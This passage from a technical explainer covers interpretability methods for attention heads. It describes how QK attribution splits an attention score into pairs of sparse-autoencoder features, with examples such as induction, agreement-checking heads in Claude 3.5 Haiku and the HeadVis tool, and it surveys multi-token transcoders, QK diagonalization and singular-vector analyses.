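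Programs can express conditions that a list of pairs can't, such as distance or the number of times a word occurs. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. On simple children's stories, the median overlap between predicted and real patterns was 70% in the best case. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* describes a method that rewrites a whole transformer's computations in a programming language for processing sequences and removes the parts that have no causal effect.

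The Python programs predict where a head attends but not what it copies. To connect a program to a particular feature, a researcher still needs the value scores, or direct feature attribution on texts where the feature fires.

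## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

QK (query-key) attribution explains why a head attended to one word instead of another in a particular text, where many features are active at every position. It splits a single attention score into contributions from pairs of active features, and each contribution is the value of one attention pair feature. Rules taken from the head's weights describe what the head would do with any pair of features, but they don't explain a particular case. Kamath and colleagues developed the method in July 2025 to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic.

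### Expanding the score

An SAE describes the residual stream at a position as a sum of active features, a constant bias $b_d$, and an error $\varepsilon_i$ that contains whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct:

$$x_i=\sum_a f_a(x_i)\,d_a+b_d+\varepsilon_i$$

The attention score multiplies the vectors at two positions through the matrix $M=W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt d$. Substituting the sum on both sides and multiplying out gives

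$$s_{ij}=\sum_{a,b}f_a(x_i)f_b(x_j)\,d_a^\top M d_b+\sum_a f_a(x_i)\,d_a^\top M b_d+\sum_b f_b(x_j)\,b_d^\top M d_b+b_d^\top M b_d+E_{ij}$$

where $E_{ij}$ collects every term that contains an error. The terms add up exactly to the score. If the model normalises the residual stream before the head reads it, the researcher first applies a linear version of that step to the feature directions. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, had already written the score in GPT-2 Small as a sum over pairs of features.

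Take the text about "Aunt Mary Sue", in which heads at the second "Mary" attend to "Sue". This table gives invented contributions for two features on each side:

| Query side, at "Mary" | "Token after 'Mary'" | "Name of aunt or uncle" | Key-side bias | Key-side error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Query-side bias | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
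| Query-side error | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The 2.0 could come from activations of 2 and 4 and a weight $d_a^\top M d_b$ of 0.25. All 16 terms add up to a score of 4.3. If the text has twelve other positions with scores of zero, the attention weight on "Sue" is $e^{4.3}/(e^{4.3}+12)\approx0.86$.

Only the four cells that pair two features depend on identified content at both positions. The cells in the query-side bias row depend on the key position alone, so a head can attend strongly to a token without any match between two tokens. Ge and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 Small that attends to square brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a bias term. The key-side bias column doesn't affect where the head attends, because it adds the same amount to every position's score and softmax cancels it.

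The table also shows why removing a feature differs from removing a pair. Without the key-side "name of aunt or uncle" feature, the score loses that whole column, which is 1.8, although the match with the same feature on the query side contributes only 1.2. To isolate the match, a researcher can compare four scores:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 4.3 |
| Key-side feature only | 3.1 |
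| Query-side feature only | 2.5 |
| Neither | 2.5 |

The interaction contrast is $4.3-3.1-2.5+2.5=1.2$, which equals the value of the pair's cell. The two are equal for any pair because the score is linear in each side separately. QK attribution therefore gives the interaction contrast for every pair of features from one run of the model. The contrast applies to the score inside one head, and the features may themselves depend on several tokens.

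Kamath and colleagues choose which heads to examine by calculating head loadings, which measure how much of one feature's influence on another passes through each head. A loading is the product of the two features' activations, the head's attention weight, and how strongly the head's value and output matrices map the first feature's direction to the second's.

### Induction as matching features

Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Tracing what the heads copy leads back to "Sally" in the first sentence, but doesn't explain why the heads attended to it.

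QK attribution showed two reasons the heads attend to "Sally". They attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested the second reason by choosing heads with high loadings (between 3% and 10% of all heads) and removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" from those heads' keys. They left the values unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

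This is good evidence that the key-side feature controls the copying. But the intervention removes a whole column of the table, so it doesn't show which query-side feature the key-side feature matches. The number of heads also overstates how many the mechanism needs. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

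The key-side feature itself depends on an earlier match. Another group of heads attends from "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt", because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." These heads write information about "Aunt" into the residual stream at "Sally". "Name of aunt or uncle" seems to need both a name and a title before it, so it is a good candidate for a stored pair feature. Kamath and colleagues left open how a name attends to the right title when a text contains several.

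With "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary" matches "token after 'Mary'", and "name of aunt or uncle" matches the same feature on the other side. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong contributions from the cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle". If the head made only one kind of match, every cell in the table would be the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so the two cross terms would have to multiply to $2.0\times1.2=2.4$, for example by being about 1.5 each. Cross terms near zero mean that the head makes at least two separate matches or, in matrix terms, that the table has rank at least 2.

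Separate matches add in the attention score, but softmax exponentiates the score, so their effects on a position's weight multiply. In the example, the "Mary" match multiplies a position's weight relative to other positions by $e^{2.0}\approx7.4$, and the aunt match multiplies it by $e^{1.2}\approx3.3$. A position with both matches has about 25 times the weight of an otherwise identical position with neither. A different aunt's name would still have 3.3 times the weight of a position with neither.

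*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes similar behaviour for sequences of tokens. An induction head gives each earlier context a weight that grows exponentially with its overlap with the current context, even if the matching tokens aren't adjacent. Copying after an exact repeat is a limiting case. Replacing one token may therefore weaken induction without stopping it, so researchers should measure the attention score as well as the model's prediction.

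### Heads that check whether two words agree

Some matches in Claude 3.5 Haiku depend on a relation instead of a shared word or category. When the model answers whether the color of a banana is yellow, it says "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it says "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected it to work out a banana's color first and then compare the result with the color in the question. They found no clear evidence of that. Instead, two groups of heads attended from the color word back to "banana":

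| Heads | Contribution of "banana" and "yellow" | Contribution of "banana" and "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Discordance heads | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

When a concordance head attends to "banana", it writes a "plausible properties of things" feature at the color word, while a discordance head writes a "discordant statements" feature there. The result of an attention pair feature becomes a stored pair feature, because whether it is present at "yellow" depends on which noun came before.

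To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the question about a yellow banana and changed only the queries of these heads, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also reversed the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch can be enough to reject it.

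These experiments varied the color but not the noun. Heads that favoured yellow over red after any noun would respond to the same steering in the same way. The attributions count against this explanation, because they identify banana features on the key side. Repeating the test with "strawberry" would settle the matter. If a concordance head's score is 2 for a true combination and −2 for a false one, the four values are:

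| | "Yellow" | "Red" |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" | 2 | −2 |
| "Strawberry" | −2 | 2 |

The interaction contrast is 8, while neither word has any effect on average. No screen for single tokens would find this dependence.

The same heads also seem to check sums. In "18+5=23", a feature for numbers five apart is active at "23" and interacts with the feature for "5". This interaction raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads. Replacing "5" with "6" reverses both effects. Here too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear evidence that the model calculated the sum first.

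Other pairs are much less specific. For the French sentence "Le contraire de 'petit' est", the model predicts "grand". QK attribution pointed to "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model predict "petit" or French words with similar meanings, such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. This pair would presumably help the head attend to many adjectives besides "petit". Which opposite the model predicts then depends on the content the head copies, rather than on the match.

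### Reading one head across many texts

An explanation of a head's behavior on one prompt may cover only a small part of what the head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool of the same name that shows a head's attention on texts from a large corpus and calculates QK attributions for individual pairs of tokens. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) report that Neuronpedia now offers the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

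One early-layer head does three jobs. Researchers had already studied how it attends from one newline to an earlier one, which helps the model keep track of line width. HeadVis showed that it also joins split words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and split years, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776". The head's queries, keys and outputs for these three cases formed separate clusters, so the head probably handles them separately. An SAE feature linked to this head could therefore be about words or years, even though the head is best known for attending between line breaks.

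In examples containing years, the QK attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The cutoff had not been visible in the attention patterns or the attributions on individual examples. The thirteen missing years matter more than their number suggests because recent years are common in ordinary text. Researchers who find such a pair of features should vary the tokens across the whole range that the feature labels seem to cover.

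One mid-layer induction head matches sounds. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", it attends from the end of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". The main query-side feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key-side feature represents a newline after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the newline, as an ordinary induction head would copy a word. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or corresponding items in two lists.

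The induction score can easily miss such heads because it measures a head's average attention on literal repeats. It is high for a head that copies "Sally" but can be low for one that matches rhymes. On Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin used this score on a text that repeats a beetle species' name to find an induction head among the 192 heads of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Testing the rhyming head with four matched inputs also requires suitable replacement words. Changing "dream" to "stream" should preserve the match, while changing it to "night" should remove it.

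Another head raises the question of when different pairs of features count as one. Kamath and colleagues found it using a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, where it attends to the correct option, "1945". A "correct answer" feature on the key side interacts with a query-side feature that is active when the model is about to give a multiple-choice answer. The "correct answer" feature also interacts with the query-side bias, so the head tends to attend to correct answers even when that query-side feature is absent. When Kamath and colleagues moved the "correct answer" feature to another option, the model's answer changed.

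In the wider corpus, none of this head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. They included dialogues and other texts in which the model was about to mention something from earlier, and the active features differed between examples. Yet when Luger and colleagues passed these features through the head's key matrix, directions that were almost at right angles in the residual stream ended up close together. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, attending to whatever content is relevant next, though they are not fully convinced. A list of separate feature pairs would not show that similarity. For the head that joins years, the features closest to a year feature after the same step were all about years.

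### The item that does not belong

Another mid-layer head often attends to the item that doesn't fit. From "Europe", it attends to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries. From "Madrid", it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. To test the pattern, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance.

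The head does this by suppressing matches. Luger and colleagues compared each country's query with the keys of cities, after subtracting the averages. The mean cosine similarity was −0.47 for a country's own cities and +0.01 for other countries' cities. The head reverses the relation found in the residual stream, where, before the head's query and key matrices, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17.

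A foreign city can therefore attract attention without matching anything. Suppose the four local cities each score −2 and the foreign city scores 0. Among the five, the foreign city gets $1/(1+4e^{-2})\approx65\%$ of the attention. QK attribution for the foreign city would show nothing unusual, because the informative terms are the negative ones at the other four cities. A researcher who examines only the position that received the attention would miss them.

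On ordinary text, the pattern was harder to recognize. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others contained only places from the same region. Luger and colleagues think the suppression is only part of what the head does with places.

### "Ivory", "a" and Zambia

In one example from the corpus, at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the same head put 0.87 of its attention on "a" in "we've had a real laugh". A list of the tokens that the head connects would include "Ivory" and "a", which have no obvious relation.

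In the QK attribution, however, the largest contribution paired a query-side feature for Ivory Coast with a key-side feature for Zambia. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country mentioned. The head again linked something that fitted the setting with something that didn't, but this time it attended from the country that didn't fit, Ivory Coast, to the one that did.

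Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to the same "a":

| Place named in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |

The word "a" is unrelated to Zambia, so the Zambian feature had to come from elsewhere. The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues looked for heads that attended from "a" to that name and found one in an earlier layer that wrote exactly the Zambian features the later head read at "a".

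The later head therefore attends from "Ivory" to "a", but it matches Ivory Coast with Zambia. Blocking attention from "Ivory" to "a" would remove the effect, which could easily mislead a researcher into thinking that the head pairs those two words. But replacing "a" with "another" might change very little, because the important content came from "chikumbuso". In the matched-input test, the earlier token to replace is "chikumbuso", even though the later head never needs to attend to it.

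The evidence for this account is strong but incomplete. Attention to "a" falls from 0.87 with Ivory Coast to 0.08 with Zambia, but it also falls to 0.27 with the median other country. The log-odds, which compare attention to "a" with attention to all other positions combined, are 1.90 for Ivory Coast, −0.99 for the median country and −2.44 for Zambia. About two thirds of the drop in log-odds therefore occurs when Ivory Coast is replaced with the median country, and the remaining third is the difference between that country and Zambia.

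Something more specific to "Ivory Coast" must therefore contribute. The way the name splits into tokens may be part of the reason, since the model processes text from left to right and "Coast" can't affect how it processes "Ivory". A name that fits in one token may produce a different query. Comparing only countries whose names split in a similar way would test this.

Luger and colleagues also varied only the later name. A complete test would also replace "chikumbuso" with the name of an Ivorian nonprofit. If the head suppresses matches between countries, attention from "Ivory" to "a" should then fall, and attention from "Zambia" should rise. Removing the Zambian features from the head's key at "a" would test the last step directly. The open-source release of HeadVis doesn't accept custom sentences, so other researchers need to run the model themselves to do these experiments.

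### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains the attention score, but what a head copies depends on the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at all other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate contributions at every position, including negative ones, but still have to search by hand for the ones that matter to how the head divides its attention among positions. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score, in which case analyzing B alone would not reveal A.

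The sign of a score is also uninformative by itself, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* found that the combined scores between features in Llama-3.1-8B were negative in almost every layer.

The same study checked whether query-key products predict real attention. It selected features whose simulated attention went mostly to a few keys and removed each one on the text that activated it most. For comparison, it removed another feature of similar size at the same position. Removing the selected features changed attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the comparison features, depending on the model and layer. For features that attracted attention as keys, the ratio was 9 to 37. This is good evidence that the products identify features that steer attention, although the experiment removed single features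 and didn't test particular pairs.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, measure effects on the attention weight itself. Their method, ACC++, doesn't use an SAE. For one head and one pair of positions, it works as follows:

1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, plus the embedding.
2. Split each output further along the directions that the head's query-key matrix reads, which come from a singular value decomposition.
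3. Estimate how much each piece changes the attention weight, taking the competing positions into account.
4. Remove the most important pieces one by one until the weight falls below a threshold.

The pieces removed this way are the explanation. An older version, which approximated the score, kept many unnecessary pieces. On the task of completing sentences about Mary and John, the newer version reduced the average number of connections from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2-2B.

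ACC++ has no error terms, because the pieces add up exactly to the score. But the pieces are harder to interpret than SAE features. A language model wrote a description of each piece, and Franco and colleagues counted the piece as interpretable if the description fitted its strongest examples significantly more often than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the pieces were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The standard is lenient, since a vague description can easily fit better than chance.

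### Distance between the tokens

The expansion at the start of this section assumes that a pair of features has the same weight at any distance. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. The contribution of a pair then depends on the distance $\tau$ between them:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{f_a(x_i)\,f_b(x_j)}{\sqrt d}\,(W_Q d_a)^\top R_\tau\,(W_K d_b)$$

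The matrix $R_\tau$ rotates the coordinates in pairs, some quickly and some slowly. Suppose a match between two features depends on one pair of coordinates that turns by 0.5 radians per token, and contributes 2 to the attention score at distance zero. It contributes $2\cos(0.5)\approx1.76$ between neighbours, 0.14 at three tokens apart, and −1.98 at six. The same two features can therefore raise the score in one sentence and lower it in another, depending on how far apart the tokens are. If the match depends on coordinates that turn by only 0.01 radians per token, its contribution hardly changes over six tokens.

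*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) uses average queries and keys to trace how the contribution of each pair of coordinates changes with distance. This gives a quick overview of a head but doesn't describe vectors far from the average. Franco and colleagues instead apply the rotation to the residual stream at each token, so they can use a single query-key matrix per head.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found strong effects of distance in a small four-layer model. They split the model's weight matrices into simple parts rather than its activations into features. One query part mattered on 96.7% of tokens and one key part on 99.8%, and their interaction was strongest at short distances. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads. The query part also interacted with a key part for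 punctuation and line breaks, and this interaction was stronger at longer distances.

If two parts or features are both active almost everywhere, as here, a strong product between them mainly encodes distance, so it is not always evidence of a token pair. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a more selective query part that is active on linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". This part mattered mostly when the verb followed "it", "there" or a similar word, as in "there is". Checking how often each side is active and recalculating the contribution at several distances helps distinguish token pairs from distance effects.

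### Errors and many small terms

The error terms can contain an important part of the score. If replacing either the query-side or the key-side vector with its SAE reconstruction preserves 80% of a score, and the two losses are independent, replacing both preserves only about 64%. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model had produced the "correct answer" feature at "1945" because much of the information from other positions was in the error terms.

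The number of pairs is another problem. With 50 active features on each side, a score has 2,500 feature pairs. If each contributes 0.05 with a random sign, their sum is typically about $0.05\times\sqrt{2500}=2.5$, which is more than the strongest match in the "Aunt Mary Sue" table. The labelled pairs at the top of a list may therefore account for less of the score than the unlabelled pairs below them. Kamath and colleagues call their account of the "Aunt Mary Sue" example a dramatic oversimplification. Anyone who reports a few pairs should state how much of the score those pairs account for, preferably as a share of the difference from the strongest competing position.

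Some small terms may come from the head itself rather than from flaws in the dictionary. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single attention heads to find an item by matching two independent properties. Each part of a property interacted only with its counterpart when the head had enough dimensions for both properties, but parts of different properties also interacted when it had too few. A head in a real model that matches many properties could have similar cross terms, even with a perfect SAE.

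Lee and colleagues also looked for matches in Llama-3.1-8B without using an SAE. They compared queries and keys when a chosen property matched and when it didn't, which isolates the directions that carry the match. In lists of fruits, animals and other items, five directions were enough to represent five categories. Swapping those directions between two items moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other. Their method avoids the problem of thousands of small terms, but it requires choosing the property in advance and leaves the rest of the score unexplained.

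Further training can also make a model's attention sparse, which leaves less of it to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies the same split into query-side and key-side features to a model trained this way. On a task about opposites, a small set of heads carried the relevant information between two positions, and the key-side features included ones for "large" and "opposite". The explanation is easier to check with fewer heads and connections, but it describes the retrained model, and the original may have divided the computation differently.

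## Training dictionaries whose units span two positions

QK attribution takes features that an SAE learned at single positions, then finds which pairs of them affect a head's attention. A dictionary can also learn directly how information moves between positions, so that each unit has a source, a destination and an attention pattern that links them. The designs tried so far differ mainly in whether they learn where attention goes, what it copies, or both.

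### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues developed the multi-token transcoder in 2025. It takes in the residual stream at every position of a text and predicts either the stream after one layer or only the output of that layer's attention. Each feature has three parts:

1. An encoder computes the feature's activation $f_m(x_j)$ at each source position $j$, as in an SAE.
2. A list of learned weights $\ell_{m,h}$, one for each head $h$, mixes the model's own attention patterns into a pattern for this feature. One more weight, $\ell_{m,0}$, belongs to an artificial pattern in which every position attends only to itself.
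3. A decoder writes the direction $d_m$ at the destination.

Leaving out biases, the feature's value at destination $i$ and the predicted output are

$$g_m(i)=\ell_{m,0}\,f_m(x_i)+\sum_{j\le i}\sum_h \ell_{m,h}\,A^h_{ij}\,f_m(x_j),\qquad \hat y_i=\sum_m g_m(i)\,d_m$$

The encoder doesn't take the destination as input, so the later token can affect a feature's contribution from an earlier position only through the attention weights. The "If … then" head described earlier put a weight of 0.75 on "If" from "then" and 0.10 on "If" from an unrelated word. If a feature has an activation of 4 on "If" and a weight of 0.8 for this head, its value is 2.4 at "then" and 0.32 at the unrelated word. Without "If", both values are zero, so the interaction contrast is 2.4 − 0.32 = 2.08.

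Now suppose the same feature is carried by a head that always puts 0.9 of its attention on the preceding token. The feature's value is then 2.88 at any word that follows "If", so the contrast is zero. Such a feature, like "token after 'Mary'", moves information between positions but depends on only one token.

### How the features sort themselves

Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. When the transcoders predicted the whole residual stream after a layer, many features put all their weight on the current token, so they acted like an MLP and moved no information between positions. Far fewer features did this when the transcoders predicted only the attention output, but some still did, which suggests that attention heads also do some purely local computation.

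A researcher can therefore tell from a feature's learned weights whether it moves information, without editing any text. But the weights describe only one layer. In the tenth layer, the residual stream at "security" may already contain information about "social", so a feature that attends only to the present token could still be a stored pair feature. The first layer is the only one where attending to the present token alone makes a feature token-level, apart from any effect of position.

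Many of the features that move information had clear patterns. One attended to whatever was out of place, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first point where repetitive code broke its pattern. Features with similar head weights tended to have related functions, including induction, predicting delimiters and tracking position within a sentence.

A common kind of feature attended positively to the present token and negatively to the preceding one. Jermyn and colleagues suggest it might work like an edge detector in image processing. Suppose the encoder's activation is 3 on every token of a French phrase in an English text, and the present and preceding positions have weights 1 and −1. The feature's value is 3 at the first French token, 0 at the later ones and −3 at the first English token after the phrase. It depends on both positions, yet its interaction contrast is $0-(-3)-3+0=0$,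 because it only subtracts one activation from the other.

### Attention superposition

The multi-token transcoder mixes several heads because a layer might carry out more attention operations than it has heads, by spreading each operation over several of them. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons. Suppose an operation should copy from "If" and ignore a later comma. One head gives "If" a weight of 0.6 and the comma 0.3, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.3. Both heads attend to the comma, but subtracting the second pattern from the first leaves 0.5 on "If" and 0 on the comma.

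To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version of the dictionary in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers treat this as moderate evidence of superposition. A more restricted dictionary will usually do worse anyway, and if two heads redundantly perform the same operation, a feature restricted to one of them will miss part of the output even though each head is easy to understand alone.

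They also found signs of operations that span layers. One SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. But values are computed from the residual stream, which carries much of its content unchanged from one layer to the next. If both layers read the same token features, a joint SAE would need half as many active features even if the layers' heads used them for unrelated operations.

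As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behavior that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. They also point out that a head with several unrelated jobs isn't evidence of superposition. The head can write each job's result in a different direction, whereas a neuron writes in only one, so later layers need other neurons to tell the neuron's meanings apart.

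### What moves and where it goes

Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether a dictionary has to learn content and movement together. They alternated between training an encoder purely as an SAE and training a second decoder that moved the encoder's features through single heads. Many of the resulting features attended broadly or mixed unrelated meanings. Except at the sparsest settings, this model reconstructed the layer no better than single-head transcoders that learned both parts together, and sometimes substantially worse. The features that best describe one position may therefore not be the units that attention moves, which is a reason for caution about pairs built from ordinary SAE features.

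Kamath and colleagues chose residual-stream SAEs to trace whole computations. When they used multi-token transcoders in every layer, reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until the error terms dominated the explanation. Multi-token transcoders also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show where information came from but not why the head attended there.

### QK diagonalization

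Jermyn and colleagues designed QK diagonalization to explain the attention patterns. It passes a head's query vectors through one encoder and its key vectors through another, then lets query feature $m$ interact only with key feature $m$:

$$s_{ij}\approx\sum_m p_m(q_i)\,r_m(k_j)$$

The name comes from picturing all possible interactions as a table of query features against key features, in which only the diagonal is filled. Each feature gives a value for every pair of positions, so it is an attention pair feature that the dictionary learns directly. For example, let a feature for "Aunt" have a query-side activation of 2 at each "Aunt" and a key-side activation of 3 at "Sally", the token after the first "Aunt":

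| Reading position | "Aunt" | "Sally" | "phoned" | "Aunt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | 0 | – | – | – |
| "Sally" | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| "phoned" | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| "Aunt" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The dashes mark later positions, which the model can't attend to. Training adds up these grids over all features, applies softmax, and compares the result with the head's real attention pattern. Penalties on the activations and on their products keep the features sparse. In a version for several heads, learned weights set how much each feature contributes to each head.

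A useful dictionary has to use far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. A head with 64 dimensions already computes its score as a sum of 64 products, so 64 terms can reproduce it exactly without training. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't find a setup that was this sparse and also produced an accurate attention pattern, which they defined as one with a normalised error below about 0.25.

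They were also puzzled that, in almost every variant, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the net effect on the scores, however large the dictionary was. With a single head, the other features were mostly inactive. With several heads, about half of the others raised the scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled. Adding features didn't reduce the error, although it normally does in an SAE.

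This doesn't mean that heads mostly perform induction, because the finding describes a reconstruction that was itself inaccurate. Induction also suits the diagonal form unusually well, since it matches content on the query side with a record of the same content on the key side. Some of the features that emerged went beyond repeated tokens and matched surnames, words for directions, or syllables within words that start with C or K.

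Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the simple form is too restrictive and have turned to features that compare several dimensions at once. In the simple form, a head that matches any surname with itself may need one feature for each surname. If the encoders produce vectors and the feature takes their dot product, a single feature can cover many surnames, but it is harder to describe. Luger and colleagues hope that most units of attention need only two to six dimensions, but they think some may need nearly as many as a whole head.

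### Dictionaries with a full table of pairs

A bilinear dictionary fills in the whole table instead of its diagonal:

$$s_{ij}\approx\sum_{a,b}p_a(x_i)\,B_{ab}\,r_b(x_j)$$

The learned weight $B_{ab}$ measures how much query feature $a$ and key feature $b$ together add to the score. One key-side feature for names can then match several query-side features, such as one for titles and one for verbs that usually take a person as their object. With 10,000 features on each side, though, each head has 100 million such weights.

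The training target also matters, because a large change in an attention score may barely change the attention weight. Suppose attention is split between two positions, one of which has a score of 0. Lowering the other's score from −8 to −12 hardly alters its weight, which is below 0.001 in both cases, while raising it from 0 to 4 increases the weight from 0.50 to 0.98. An objective that reconstructs scores or query and key vectors gives the two changes equal importance. Comparing attention patterns instead avoids using features on the first kind of change, and a learned mask can then remove the pairs that aren't needed to reproduce the pattern.

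*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* builds a similar table from an existing SAE without any training. *S$^3$-Attention* (2026), which retrieves relevant passages from long texts, trains a single TopK SAE on key vectors and also uses it to encode queries, so a query and a key match if they activate the same feature.

Matching by number ignores part of the attention score. If $z_m$ and $y_n$ are the activations for the query and the key, and both sides use the directions $d_m$, then apart from biases and reconstruction errors

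$$q\cdot k\approx\sum_{m,n}z_m\,y_n\,(d_m\cdot d_n)$$

A dictionary with more features than dimensions can't have all its directions at right angles, so two different features can also add to the dot product. If they have a cosine similarity of 0.3 and activations of 4 and 5, they add 6, while a shared feature with activations of 2 and 2 adds 4. A shared feature can therefore suggest a candidate pair, but a researcher still has to check how much the pair adds to the score.

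### Singular vectors as candidate pairs

Singular value decomposition gives a list of pairs directly from a head's weights. It rewrites the query-key matrix as a sum of simple parts, so the attention score becomes

$$s_{ij}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)\,(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

with the division by $\sqrt d$ absorbed into the singular values $\sigma_k$. Each part pairs one query-side direction $u_k$ with one key-side direction $v_k$, as in QK diagonalization, but needs no training. Nor does the researcher have to choose a property in advance, as with the contrastive covariances of Lee and colleagues. The sum is exact. What remains uncertain is whether the directions correspond to anything the model represents.

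*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tested this in a toy model with known features. The model stored 20 features in 10 dimensions and had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, these two features lined up with the head's top pair of singular vectors and had become orthogonal to all the other features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to match, all the matched features lined up with singular vectors.

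They also proved why this happens for a single pair. If the query-side feature is $x_1$ and the columns of $X$ are all the query-side features, training gives

$$u_1\propto(XX^\top)^{-1}x_1$$

When features spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and $u_1$ points exactly along $x_1$. When they spread unevenly, $u_1$ tilts away from $x_1$. Franco and colleagues estimated how uneven GPT-2's features are, using SAE directions as stand-ins for them. In a toy model with nearly the greatest unevenness they found, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

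They tested a consequence of this alignment in real models. If a head attends because of a few matched features, a few singular-vector pairs should account for most of the difference between the chosen position's score and the average score of the competing positions. When the models completed sentences about Mary and John, one to four pairs were typically enough in the heads studied in Pythia-160M, and most heads in GPT-2 also needed only a small number. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed the sparsity in Pythia, even though the singular values stayed the same. The largest contributions often came from directions with small singular values, so keeping only the directions with the largest values would miss them.

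The rotation test is better evidence than the count of one to four, because the count stops as soon as the largest terms add up to at least the total, even if the remaining terms are large and cancel. With contributions of 3, 2, −1.5 and −1, the total is 2.5, so the first term is enough and the count is 1.

The method is also limited as a source of token-pair features. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 singular-vector pairs, far fewer than the surnames it might match. Such a pair also raises the score when both projections are negative, so it can cover two unrelated matches in opposite directions. If two matches are equally strong, the decomposition isn't unique and can return mixtures of them. Franco and colleagues avoided this problem in their larger toy models by giving the pairs different strengths.

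### Low-rank sparse attention

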